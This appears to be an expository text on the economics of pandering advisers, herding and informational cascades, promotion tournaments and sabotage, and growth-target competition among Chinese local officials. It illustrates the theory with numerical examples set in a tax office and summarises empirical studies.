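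Each fair adviser who avoids the steep recommendation makes it look worse for the others, which pushes more of them to avoid it too. If half of the fair advisers with evidence for the steep rise avoid recommending it, the chance that someone who does recommend it is fair falls to 50 per cent. If all of them avoid it, the chance falls to zero and the head learns nothing from her advisers.

Learning the outcome reduces the problem but does not remove it. If an adviser's steep recommendation proves right, he has a 75 per cent chance of being fair in the superior's eyes, whereas saying "modest" would have made the superior certain he was fair. Prat notes that when the audience sees both the advice and the truth, biased advisers in Morris's model behave more as the superior would like, but fair ones may take extreme positions to set themselves apart.

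### Steering a superior who might say no

Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) show in *Pandering to Persuade* that an adviser may pander even if he doesn't care about his reputation and agrees with his superior about which project is best. They assume only that he dislikes her fallback option more than she does.

Suppose the head can buy a computer system, hire more inspectors or keep the money. With the values from Che and colleagues' example, the computer system is worth either 1 or 7 and the inspectors either 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. The deputy knows these values and benefits from either project as much as she does, but he gets nothing if she keeps the money. If he always recommends the better project, a recommended computer system is worth 7 and recommended inspectors are worth 5 on average. She therefore accepts either recommendation as long as keeping the money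 is worth no more than 5 to her.

If the money is worth 5.2, she would reject an honest recommendation of the inspectors. The deputy therefore recommends the computer system in a third of the cases in which it is worth 1 and the inspectors 4. His recommendations of the inspectors become more credible because he makes fewer of them when the inspectors are worth only 4. She accepts every recommendation of the computer system and one in four recommendations of the inspectors. A deputy who knows that the values are 1 and 4 is then indifferent between the two recommendations, since a quarter of 4 is 1.

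He panders toward the computer system even though it is worth less on average (4 against 5), because it looks better once he has recommended it. The pandering increases with the value of the money, and at 5.5 he misleads her in two thirds of those cases, or one in six overall. Above 5.5 his advice has no effect and she always keeps the money. Her average payoff is 6 while he is honest, 5.75 when the money is worth 5.2, and 5.5 when it is worth 5.5, so raising the value of the money leaves her worse off. If she let him choose, she would always get 6. Che and colleagues find more generally that full delegation is better than listening to the adviser whenever he would pander.

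### Defiance and exaggeration

So far, the advisers in the reputation models haven't known how able they are. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu consider a subordinate who alone knows how accurate his evidence is. Following an instruction can be sensible deference, but he may disobey to make others believe that his evidence is accurate. Kim and Ryu show that disobedience can signal high ability in equilibrium.

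Suppose the deputies know whether they are able or guessing, and the head never learns which rise was right. If every guesser played safe and said "steep", only able deputies would say "modest", so saying it would prove ability. Some guessers would therefore say "modest" too. When 30 per cent of them do so, the head puts the chance that a deputy is able at 50 per cent whichever answer he gives, and nobody gains by switching. If more guessers said "modest", that answer would make a deputy look less able than "steep" would. The deputies' advice is right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent if all the guessers had played safe. If the head does learn which rise was right, no guesser in this example gains by defying her.

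In a 1996 model by Prendergast and Lars Stole, managers make decisions, and their evaluators see each decision but not whether it was right. An able manager trusts his own information more, so his decisions lie further from what everyone expects. A newcomer who wants to look able exaggerates by going further still. Suppose everyone expects 10 and a new deputy's best estimate is 14. He loses half the squared gap between his target and his estimate, and gains three eighths of the squared gap between 10 and the head's guess of his estimate. In equilibrium he sets a target one and a half times as far from 10 as his estimate is, which is 16, and the head correctly infers that his estimate is 14.

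The more he cares about his career, the more he exaggerates. If his reputation has a weight of one instead of three eighths, he sets a target of 18, and if it has a weight of three, he sets 22. A larger weight always moves the target further from 10, with no fixed ceiling, but each weight gives a definite target.

The same motive later makes people cling to their decisions. Swank and Visser (2013), in *Learning from Others?*, explain that changing course means admitting that the earlier choice was wrong. A manager who exaggerated his new information as a newcomer will therefore understate it once he has a record to defend. Their paper extends the analysis to two people, such as doctors at different hospitals, who have each tried a treatment for the same problem and could learn from each other. If observers judge each doctor only by results at his own hospital, the two exchange information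 well. If observers can compare the hospitals, each doctor looks better when the other adopts his treatment, so each has a reason to oversell it and neither believes the other.

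## Herding: copying those who spoke first

In the models so far, deputies mostly try to guess what the head thinks. In a meeting they can also hear one another, and those who speak late often repeat those who spoke early, which economists call herding. In an informational cascade, a deputy copies his colleagues because their choices are evidence, and enough of them outweigh his own information. In reputational herding, he copies them because being wrong alone would damage his reputation more than being wrong along with others.

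### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who choose between two options one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not their evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model that year.

Suppose the steep and the modest rise are equally likely to be right, and each deputy's evidence is independently correct 70 per cent of the time. A deputy who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows his own. The first deputy says what he found. If he says "steep" and the second found "modest", the two findings cancel out, the second says "modest", and the third is in the same position as the first. But if the second also says "steep", a third deputy who found "modest" has two findings against his one. The steep rise then has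 a 70 per cent chance of being right, so he says "steep" too. He would have said it whatever he had found, so the fourth deputy learns nothing from him and faces the same choice, as does everyone after that.

A cascade therefore starts as soon as one side leads by two. Two deputies in a row are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent. Otherwise they cancel out and the count starts again with the next two, so the group ends up on the wrong side in 9 cases out of 58, or 15.5 per cent. A cascade starts within the first ten deputies 98.7 per cent of the time. Adding a thousand more would not reduce the 15.5 per cent, because deputies who copy add no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which makes early agreement less informative and raises the figure to about 25 per cent.

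If the first two deputies agree, a head who understands this is 84.5 per cent sure of the answer, and she is no surer after ten agree. If she treated the ten statements as independent findings, she would be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

### Why a little news can break it

Suppose a hundred deputies have said "steep", and the auditors then publish a study, as accurate as one deputy's, that favours the modest rise. The hundred statements reflect only two findings, so the study reduces the lead from two to one. The next deputy who finds "modest" now sees balanced evidence and reports that finding. This removes the lead, and two more findings for the modest rise would start a cascade in the other direction.

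Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this kind of herding with conformity that rests on punishment or on the convenience of doing what others do, which gets harder to break as more people join. They calculate that a line of 1,000 people whose evidence is correct 75 per cent of the time ends in the right cascade 81 per cent of the time if there is no public news. This rises to 86 per cent with an average of one public finding and 98 per cent with an average of ten.

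Their real cases are weaker evidence than their calculations. In one New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent in 1949 after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The growers could have made these choices without copying anybody, although the pattern looks like a cascade that broke. The new corn yielded three times as much, which was a good reason to try it, and growers who ate their own corn could taste the difference themselves.

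### Figures instead of yes or no

Cascades depend on people having only a few options to choose from. Suppose instead that the deputies can name any figure and nobody favours one beforehand. The first finds 14 and says 14. The second finds 8, averages the two and says 11. The third can work out that the second found 8, so if he also finds 8, he averages all three and says 10. Each deputy's figure uses all the evidence so far, so the group's figure gets more accurate with each speaker. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Lee's proof that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range. They attribute the herding in Banerjee's model, where people also choose from a continuous range, to its unusual payoffs, which reward only an exact hit.

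Copying returns if the office sets targets in steps of 5. A fourth deputy who finds 14 and knows all three earlier findings gets an average of 11 but still has to say 10, the nearest step.

### Being wrong in company

A deputy in a cascade wants the right answer, but managers may also copy others to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that such managers may ignore substantial private information, which is rational for them but inefficient for society.

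As before, half the deputies are able and half only guess, and nobody knows who is which. But an able deputy's evidence is now correct only 80 per cent of the time, and all able deputies see the same evidence, so they are right together and wrong together. The two rises are again equally likely to be right. The first deputy says "steep" and the second has found "modest", which leaves him thinking that either could be right. The head will later learn the answer. If she expects honest advice, she will put the chance that the second deputy is able at one of these figures:

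| | He proves right | He proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He agrees with the first deputy | 65% | 46% |
| He contradicts the first deputy | 53% | 13% |

He can expect his reputation to average 56 per cent if he agrees and 33 per cent if he doesn't, so he says "steep". Once the head realises that every deputy who speaks second does this, she learns nothing from his agreement and his reputation stays at 50 per cent, which is still better than the 33 per cent he can expect if he disagrees.

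This result depends on able people's errors being correlated. Two able deputies never disagree, so a disagreement shows that at least one of them is guessing. Able deputies sometimes make the same mistake, so a shared mistake is partly excusable. If able deputies were always right, a mistake would show that a deputy was guessing, however many colleagues had made it too, and the second deputy would expect 33 per cent either way.

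Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding needed correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. If errors are independent, a deputy's reputation depends only on whether he is right. When the two rises start out equally likely, a second deputy whose evidence contradicts the first's report is indifferent between them. But if everyone starts by giving the steep rise a 60 per cent chance, the first deputy's evidence for "steep" and the second's for "modest" cancel out, leaving the chance at 60 per cent, so the second also says "steep". This hurts the head if wrongly expecting a steep rise would harm her much more than wrongly expecting a modest one, since the deputy considers only which is more likely.

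Correlation matters more when deputies have some private idea of their own ability. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, with the figures above, a deputy who has had encouraging news about himself will contradict the first speaker only if his chance of being able is at least 67 per cent when errors are correlated, or 55 per cent when they are independent. But then some deputies without such news also contradict the first speaker, to pass for encouraged ones, which wastes good information through contradiction instead of copying.

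### What people do in experiments

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested cascades in a laboratory in 1997. Participants received private evidence about which of two states was true, then announced their guesses in turn, and were rewarded for being right. Cascades formed, and Anderson and Holt thought their data fitted the theory very well. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own experiment to test whether people weigh evidence as the theory assumes, and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than the theory did.

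The two rules give different advice only when a person should go against their own evidence. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) combined 13 such experiments and found that players in this position chose wrongly more often than not. The average player abandoned their own evidence only if the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, when anything better than even should have been enough. In Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, players in this position earned 53 per cent of what was possible, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

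Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, repeated Weizsäcker's analysis on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, nearly all from the same experiments. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the players' evidence from the data, but they used the true values, which the experimenters had set in advance. They found that people who should have followed others stuck to their own evidence 40 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis. These people still earned 87 per cent of what the best choice would have earned. When people should have followed their own evidence, they did so 92 per cent of the time.

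People do copy, but less than the theory predicts. In the cascade example, the third deputy's evidence has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong, which is only just past the point at which the average participant starts to copy (61 per cent in the later analysis). Some deputies in his place would stick to "modest". They would be more likely to be wrong, but they would give those after them some new evidence, so real groups probably settle on an answer later and less firmly than the model's do.

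In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) varied what participants earned money for. When they paid each person for being right, cascades formed, as they had for Anderson and Holt. Far fewer formed when they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, presumably because revealing one's own evidence then helps the majority reach the right answer. When they paid people more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, substantial cascades appeared. This last treatment comes closest to reputational herding, although participants earned money directly for agreeing and had no reputation to protect.

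Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of herding are hard to tell apart. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention studies that found correlated errors among security analysts, and argue that reputational herding can produce such correlation even if the analysts' own evidence is independent.

### Who should speak first

Suppose the head calls a meeting and follows the majority, and her deputies only want to be right. The next table shows how often she chooses correctly when they speak in turn and when they write their answers in secret. As in the first example, each deputy's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time.

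| Number of deputies | Speaking in turn | Writing in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 11 | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| 21 | 84.5% | 97.4% |

Speaking in turn does no harm with three deputies, because the third could not have outvoted the first two if those two agreed, and it does little harm with five. Secrecy is worth the trouble in large meetings, but even there only some deputies need to answer secretly. If the first five of eleven deputies write down their answers in secret, and the other six see these and then speak in turn, the head is right 89.6 per cent of the time.

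The order of speaking also matters. Suppose one of the eleven is slightly better informed than the rest, with evidence that is correct 71 per cent of the time. If he speaks first, everyone else follows him, even those with contrary evidence, and the group is right only 71 per cent of the time. If he speaks last, it is right 84 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that the best-informed people should speak last, though they doubt this would happen by itself, since those people have the least reason to wait. The advice fails for someone far better informed if the head simply counts votes. A deputy whose evidence is correct 90 per cent of the time would bring the group to 90 per cent by speaking first, because everyone would follow him, but to only about 85 per cent by speaking last, because colleagues already in a cascade would outvote him. He should speak last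 only if the head is ready to follow him against the majority.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest that patients seeking a second medical opinion consider not telling the second doctor the first opinion, and that groups work separately and combine their conclusions later. They derive this advice from the model and did not test it on real meetings. Asking for findings before recommendations helps here too, because later speakers can then add up the findings, and eleven deputies do as well speaking openly as in secret.

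Having deputies report their findings openly may not help if they care about their reputation, because they can slant what they say they found. Keeping their reports secret from one another works better. In the example with correlated errors, a second deputy who hasn't heard the first reports his own evidence honestly, because it is his best guide to his colleague's answer. He can still guess what the head wants, though. Robin and colleagues found that people shift their stated opinions toward those of whoever sets their pay, so the head should withhold her own view until the end.

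Neither model of herding takes a group beyond the options it started with. If the deputies must choose between 10 and 15, a cascade ends at 10 or at 15, and the hundredth speaker says the same as the third. If they can name any figure, their estimates stay between the lowest and the highest finding. Herding could still raise the target year after year if each meeting chose between the current figure and a higher one, but only because somebody kept adding a higher option to the agenda. Neither model covers the third deputy in the tax office, who hears 14 and 15 and then says 18. He gains nothing by matching his colleagues, because he has to beat them to get the one vacant post above them.

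## Promotion contests and wasted effort

Economists call a contest like the third deputy's a rank-order tournament, because the reward depends only on who comes out ahead. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how hard people try in such a contest and when a firm benefits from holding one. Their model is about useful work, but the condition that determines effort in it also determines how far rivals go when they compete in flattery or harshness.

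### How much a prize makes people do

Suppose two deputies compete for the post, and the head will promote whoever increases revenue more. Each deputy's result is the sum of his effort and his luck, and the head can't separate them. The winner gets the same promotion whatever the margin.

The post pays 20,000 euros more than the loser's job. When the two are level, another point of revenue raises a deputy's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 2,000 euros to him. Points get harder to raise, and each costs him 400 euros times the number he has already raised. He stops at 5, where the next would cost 2,000. In Lazear and Rosen's notation the condition is

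C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The left side is the marginal cost of effort μ. The right side is the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay, multiplied by g(0), the rate at which a little more effort raises the chance of winning when the rivals are level.

Since both deputies raise 5 points, their efforts cancel out and luck decides who wins, but neither can ease off without giving the other a lead. The office still gets the revenue, and if a point is worth 2,000 euros to it, 5 is the right number. With a pay gap of 30,000 euros, each would raise 7.5 points, and the last would take effort worth 3,000 euros to him and earn the office only 2,000. Lazear and Rosen argue that competition between firms corrects this, because firms with too wide a gap lose workers to firms with a narrower one. This correction is weaker in a ministry or ruling party whose officials have nowhere else to go.

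Luck weakens the incentive. If it counted for twice as much, a point would improve a deputy's chance by only 5 percentage points, and the head would need a gap of 40,000 to get the same effort. Lazear and Rosen explain a president's high salary as a way to motivate everyone below him, which is why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills have not increased that much. Some luck is necessary, however. If results measured effort almost exactly, whoever did slightly more would nearly always win, and the rivals would keep outdoing each other until one was better off giving up.

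The head could instead reward any deputy who beats a fixed standard. This can produce the same effort, and a deputy then has no need to react when a colleague says 15. Ranking, however, cancels out whatever affects everyone equally, such as a bad year or a supervisor who marks all her staff too harshly. This is one reason to rank local officials against each other, as many economists think China has done.

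### Spending that only buys chances

Now suppose the deputies compete with things the office has no use for, such as lavish receptions in the head's honour. In the simplest version, each rival's chance of winning equals his share of their total spending, as if he were buying lottery tickets. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who also wrote about control loss.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and two rivals have each spent 25. Spending one more unit would raise a rival's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 26/51, or 50.98 per cent, which is worth 0.98 but costs 1. Spending one less would save 1 but reduce his expected winnings by 1.02. So both stay at 25. With n equal rivals who each spend x, another unit raises a rival's chance by (n − 1)/(n²x). He stops when 100 times that figure equals the unit's cost of 1, so x = 100(n − 1)/n².

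| Rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Average gain left to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

More rivals waste more between them, although each one does less. An observer who watched only individual deputies would think a contest among ten fairly tame. The total approaches 100 and never passes it, because a rival who expected to lose money on average would stay out. (Other kinds of contest can draw bids above the value of the prize, and a later section deals with them.)

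### Long hours as proof of character

People may also overwork to show what sort of workers they are. This problem is usually called the rat race, after Akerlof's (1976) *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*. Large law firms are the standard example. Partners share the firm's income, so each gains from having colleagues who are inclined to work hard, and they look for this trait when deciding which associates (salaried junior lawyers) to promote.

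Suppose a partnership is worth 300,000 euros to any associate. Each weekly hour above 45, kept up until the decision, costs a keen associate 15,000 euros in lost leisure and a less keen one 30,000. If 50 hours were enough for promotion, the less keen would work them too, bearing a cost of 150,000 for a prize of 300,000. They drop out only above 55 hours. The keen therefore work slightly more than 55 hours, at a cost of just over 150,000 euros each, even if the firm has little use for the extra work, because an associate who works less looks like one of the less keen. The extra hours are the same kind of signal as the official's excess harshness, except that the signaller bears the cost instead of the taxpayer.

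Lazear and Rosen reach a similar result when firms can't tell able workers from less able ones. Everybody wants to join the contest with the abler workers. A firm can keep the less able out by widening the gap between the prizes, but the able then work too hard.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, looked for a rat race in data they collected from two large law firms. They report that firms use associates' billable hours (the hours charged to clients) as an indicator of their propensity to work hard, and they conclude that associates work too many hours as a result. Two firms are a small sample, and long hours can also reflect heavy demand or how much a junior lawyer has to learn. If associates are in a rat race, they would accept less pay for less work but are afraid to ask.

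Later surveys fit this. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that more than half of the "Gen-Z" associates surveyed by the recruiting firm Major, Lindsey & Africa would trade part of their salary for fewer billable hours. In the recruiter's survey of partners, billable hours alone were not associated with significantly higher pay, while bringing in clients and charging higher rates were. If hours mainly serve to prove character before promotion, they should matter less afterwards, although partners also do different work. Bloomberg Law's *Associates Feel Market Swings as Partners’ Paydays Soar* (2026), based on a yearly survey with more than 1,400 responses in 2025, reports that pressure over billable hours remains high, especially among less experienced lawyers. None of these surveys shows whether the long hours come from a rat race or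 from an ordinary tournament with too large a prize.

### Sabotage and gambles

Since only the ranking counts, lowering a rival's score by a point helps a deputy as much as raising his own by a point. He might sit on a file his colleague needs, or hint to the head that the man who said 14 lacks commitment. Lazear (1989) showed in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when rewards depend on comparison, narrower pay differences reduce such sabotage, so some pay compression within the group is efficient.

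Suppose that, in the 20,000-euro contest, each point of damage to a rival's result costs a deputy 1,000 euros times the number of points he has already destroyed. He stops at 2 points. Each deputy then produces 5 points and loses 2 to his colleague's sabotage, leaving the office with 3 points worth 6,000 euros. But his efforts cost him the equivalent of 7,000 euros, 5,000 for his own work and 2,000 for sabotage, so the contest produces a net loss of 1,000 euros per deputy. Once the head allows for sabotage, the best gap falls from 20,000 euros to about 8,600.

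Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, had participants do a real task in a series of contests, varying the payoffs and whether people faced the same rival every time. Participants who kept the same rival chose sabotage less often, though they were not gentler in every respect. They also performed worse, because the less able among them did badly, perhaps after concluding that they couldn't win.

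Someone who is losing may also gamble. Suppose a deputy is 4 points behind with a month to go, and the luck still to come has a standard deviation of 2 points. If he carries on as before, he has about a 2 per cent chance of overtaking his rival. He could instead accuse the district's largest employer of fraud on thin evidence. On average that would cost the office a point of revenue, but it would raise the standard deviation to 8 and his chance of winning to 27 per cent. This problem doesn't arise in Lazear and Rosen's model because workers there can't choose how much luck affects their results.

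Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, study two experts whom an evaluator compares. Both can report honestly in equilibrium if they start with the same reputation, but an expert who starts ahead may deliberately misreport what he knows to make the comparison less informative and keep his lead.

### Agreeing one's way to promotion

In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who gather private information, use it to make an investment decision, and compete for promotion. They find that these employees agree too much with their supervisor's preconceptions when her opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards.

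The choice between a steep and a modest rise illustrates why. As in the example of advisers and their reputations, the steep rise starts with a 70 per cent chance of being right, but a deputy's evidence for the modest rise makes the modest rise 56 per cent likely to be right. Two deputies each recommend a rise, and the head promotes the one whose recommendation she finally thinks is better. If they agree, she tosses a coin. If they disagree and she never learns which rise was right, she promotes the one who said "steep".

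Suppose a deputy has found evidence for the modest rise and expects his rival to say "steep". If he also says "steep", he has an even chance of winning. If he says "modest", he wins only if he is right and his superior finds out. When she finds out 80 per cent of the time, saying "modest" wins 45 per cent of the time, so he says "steep". Saying "modest" is the better choice only if she finds out at least 89 per cent of the time. This threshold is the same if he expects his rival to say "modest". It would fall to 75 per cent if she thought the steep rise only 60 per cent likely.

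Nyman and Cummins list several remedies, the first of which is, surprisingly, a larger prize. In the example, this doesn't change what a deputy says about given evidence, because it raises his expected winnings from either answer in the same proportion. But it may lead him to study harder, and if his evidence were correct 90 per cent of the time instead of 75, he would do better to be honest as long as she found out in at least 63 per cent of cases. When better evidence is too expensive, the firm may do better to give up on incentives. This may be why they found, in the published version of their paper, that the danger of yes-men can push both the prize and the effort to gather information either to zero or above the efficient level.

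The firm can also have a committee judge the contest, so that no single supervisor's opinion counts for much. If a deputy thought the committee only 60 per cent likely to lean toward the steep rise, he would be honest as long as it learned the answer at least 62 per cent of the time. Holding contests among people with similar tasks is another remedy. Luck that affects both rivals then cancels out when they are compared, so later results are presumably a better guide to who judged well.

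The last option is to drop the contest and give each employee his own contract. A deputy who earns a bonus whenever his advice proves right has no reason to echo the head, as long as she learns the right answer at least occasionally. If she can judge his advice only against her own opinion, an individual bonus produces the yes-men of Prendergast's 1993 model.

### What keeps the waste within bounds

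Distortion in these contests is limited because the prize is fixed and the marginal cost of distorting rises. If the two deputies competed in harshness instead of revenue, with the same prize and the same costs, each would go 5 points too far and stop. A new vacancy the next year would again lead each to go 5 points too far from the same baseline, so the waste would recur but the distortion would not grow.

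However, the bound depends on how much of the cost each rival pays himself. In the contest for a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each when the money is their own. If taxpayers cover three quarters of every reception, each deputy holds one that costs 100, because his own share is still 25. Together they spend 200 on a prize worth 100, but pay only 50 themselves. If each paid only one per cent of the cost, each reception would cost 2,500. The total is always finite as long as the rivals bear some of the cost, but it can exceed the prize.

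Faking has the same effect on appearances. If two rival deputies can each spend 25 and look as if they had spent 100, both look four times as devoted as they are, and neither gains on the other. They waste less money, but a head who believes the displays will think the policy is far more popular with her staff than it is.

The third deputy's 18 per cent is an extreme case, because saying 18 is no harder than saying 15, and he hopes to be in the post above before he has to collect it, so only the head's disbelief can stop him from going higher.

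## Growth contests among Chinese local officials

Economists have studied the promotion contest among Chinese local officials more closely than any other. China has 31 provincial units, which contain 333 prefectures (mostly cities with their surrounding countryside) and 2,862 counties. Leaders at each level want posts at the level above, and many economists think the Communist Party gives those posts to officials whose regions' economies grow fastest. Other rewards are weak. *Bureaucrat promotion land expropriation and economic performance* (2021) notes that bureaucrats around the world run little risk of dismissal and are paid according to seniority.

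### Comparing provinces with one another

China's central government can't easily tell how much of a province's bad year was its leader's fault and how much was due to events outside his control, such as a world recession. Eric Maskin, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu argued in 2000 that the government dealt with this problem through yardstick competition, in which a superior judges each subordinate by comparing his results with those of others in a similar position.

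Suppose leaders' ability and local luck each add a variance of 1 to provincial growth, and national conditions add 9. If the centre looks at one province alone, it should attribute 9 per cent of any unexpected growth to the leader's ability. If it compares the province with the average of the other 30, national conditions cancel out, and it should attribute 48 per cent of the province's lead to the leader's ability. A leader whose province grows by 8 per cent when the others average 6 has therefore probably done better than one whose province grows by 12 per cent when the others average 14.

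The comparison works only to the extent that the provinces are alike. A collapse in exports hurts Guangdong much more than Tibet, so a simple ranking would put good leaders on the coast at a disadvantage.

### Does growth win promotion?

In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) found that stronger economic performance made top provincial leaders more likely to be promoted and less likely to be removed from office between 1979 and 1995. Many later papers on China's growth start from this result.

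Later data suggest that growth can have a real but very small effect on promotion. In *Target Setting in Tournaments*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) analysed 517 contests among the party secretaries and mayors of prefectures from 2003 to 2014. They gave each leader a score and assumed that his chance of promotion equalled his share of the province's total score, as in a Tullock contest. A point of growth adds 0.014 to the score, which is statistically significant after controlling for age, tenure and education. Another year in office adds 0.306, about as much as 22 points of growth. With typical values for the other variables, an extra point of growth raises a leader's chance of promotion from 13 per cent to about 13.1 per cent. A long run of good years may count for more, because growth in a single year is a noisy measure of a leader's record.

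Wiebe (2020), in *Essays in Chinese political economy*, found no link between growth and promotion among prefecture leaders, whichever definition of promotion, regression model or measure of growth he used. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he re-analysed five papers that had reported a link and concluded that their results depend on data errors or disappear under reasonable changes to the method. He did find some evidence of a growth contest among county leaders, but describes it as only a correlation.

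The main rival explanation for provincial leaders' promotions is personal ties. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu argued in 2012 that factional ties to top leaders helped officials rise and that growth did not. Su and Tao's *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024) similarly concluded that work ties with central leaders improved provincial officials' chances of promotion from 1978 to 2020, while economic performance did not. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found in 2015 that connections and performance are complements, so growth helps an official more if he has worked with a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body.

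The two accounts of connections imply that a connected official has less need to exaggerate growth if ties are enough to win promotion, but more reason to do so than any other official if ties make growth count for more.

Su and Tao also question whether the party could run the kind of growth contest economists imagine. Its official assessments use five criteria, and growth is only part of one of them, work achievement. The final rating depends on the opinions of peers, subordinates and superiors, and the party treats assessment and promotion as separate procedures. The system also took shape only in the late 1990s, too late to explain earlier growth. If they are right, Chinese officials work under subjective evaluation, which leaves room for flattery.

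Local officials may also compete by doing favours. Ting Chen and James Kung found that provincial party secretaries who sold land at a discount to "princeling" firms, which belong to relatives of Politburo members, were more likely to be promoted, and that larger discounts helped more. Manso (2026), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, found that nearly a third of the land transactions in their data were exact duplicates. Removing them lowered the discount only from 57 to 55 per cent in the sample of neighbouring plots. She adds that Wiebe had found an error in the study's data on mayors' promotions, but correcting it did not change the result.

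Even if the growth contest hardly exists, officials may still pursue growth because they wrongly believe it will win them promotion. Studies therefore also need to look at how officials behave.

### Why targets rise on the way down

The clearest trace of competition in their behaviour is in the growth targets that each level of government announces. Since the economic reforms these targets have been guidelines that nobody has to meet. Even so, the lower the level, the higher the target, a pattern that Li and colleagues call top-down amplification. Their figures, in per cent a year, are:

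| Year | Central target | Average provincial target | Average prefectural target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| 2008 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| 2012 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| 2015 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 |

County targets from three provinces, Shanxi, Fujian and Gansu, show a further step up.

In Li and colleagues' model, superiors choose higher targets because these make promotion more sensitive to growth, which leads local leaders to work harder. Suppose a leader's score is 5 plus his growth rate minus the target. If he grows at 10 per cent and the target is 10, his score is 5, and another point of growth raises it by a fifth. If the target is 11, his score is 4, and another point raises it by a quarter.

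A superior who sets the target too high will find that some subordinates give up. With k equal rivals for a post worth V, each rival's chance is worth V/k to him, so the best target is the one at which his effort costs him exactly that much. At that point, a 1 per cent increase in a leader's growth rate (from 10 to 10.1, say) must raise his score by

2k/(k − 1) per cent.

This comes to 2.07 for 31 provinces, 2.2 for a province with 11 prefectures and 2.25 for a prefecture with 9 counties. When there are fewer rivals, each has a better chance of winning and so will accept a more demanding target.

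In support of this, Li and colleagues found that provinces with more rival cities set lower targets. They counted as rivals only the cities that together produce 70 per cent of a province's output, and each additional rival was associated with a target about 0.13 points lower. The total number of cities had no significant effect.

The model correctly predicts that lower levels of government set higher growth targets, but the number of rivals can explain only a small part of the gaps between levels. With the scoring rule above and growth of 10 per cent, the model predicts that provincial targets will exceed the central one by 0.3 percentage points and that prefectural targets will exceed provincial ones by 0.1. In 2012 the actual gaps were 3.6 and more than 2. The model also needs scores to respond much more strongly to growth than Li and colleagues estimated. They found that scores rise by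 about 0.1 per cent when growth rises by 1 per cent.

Officials may instead set high targets to show loyalty, like the third deputy, who says 18 to look keen. Li and colleagues tested this by including each leader's own target alongside his score, and found that announcing a higher target did not improve his chance of promotion. This is evidence against the idea that officials set high targets to win promotion, but they may still do so to avoid standing out. Everyone might add 2 points for fear that a modest target would look half-hearted, even though no one gains from it.

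The history of growth targets suggests that local officials watch what the top leaders want. In 1991 and 1992, when those leaders disagreed about market reform, more than a quarter of provinces set targets below the centre's 6 per cent. Deng Xiaoping toured the south in 1992 to promote reform, and the centre raised its target to 8.5 per cent. The average provincial target rose from 6.8 to 10.4 per cent, and only three provinces set targets below the centre's. In 2014 Xi Jinping announced a "New Normal" of modest growth, in which growth would count for less in officials' evaluations. By 2015 the gap between provincial and prefectural targets had shrunk from more than 2 percentage points to half a point, and some provinces set targets below the centre's for the first time since at least 1997.

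Officials also act on their targets. A province that raises its target by a point reports about half a point more growth, and its electricity consumption, which is harder to fake, grows about a point faster. From 2004 to 2012 the gap between central and prefectural targets stayed between about 4 and 6 points, so amplification in this period was large but limited. The grain targets of 1958 did much more harm. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China’s Great Famine*, estimate that counties with a target one standard deviation higher had 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960.

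### Building, borrowing and overstating

An official who wants to look able can also raise growth in ways that later harm his region. Wei Xiong's "Mandarin model", named after the officials of imperial China, describes this problem. In it, as in Holmström's model of career concerns, superiors treat output as evidence of ability.

Suppose a prefecture has a GDP of 200 billion yuan a year and no underlying growth. Its leader borrows 10 billion to build a district that nobody needs. GDP includes construction whether or not anyone moves in, so the figure rises by 5 per cent. To show 5 per cent again the next year, he has to borrow 20.5 billion, and by the fourth year 43 billion. He then leaves for a better post, and his successor inherits a debt of 105 billion and an economy that will shrink as soon as the building stops.

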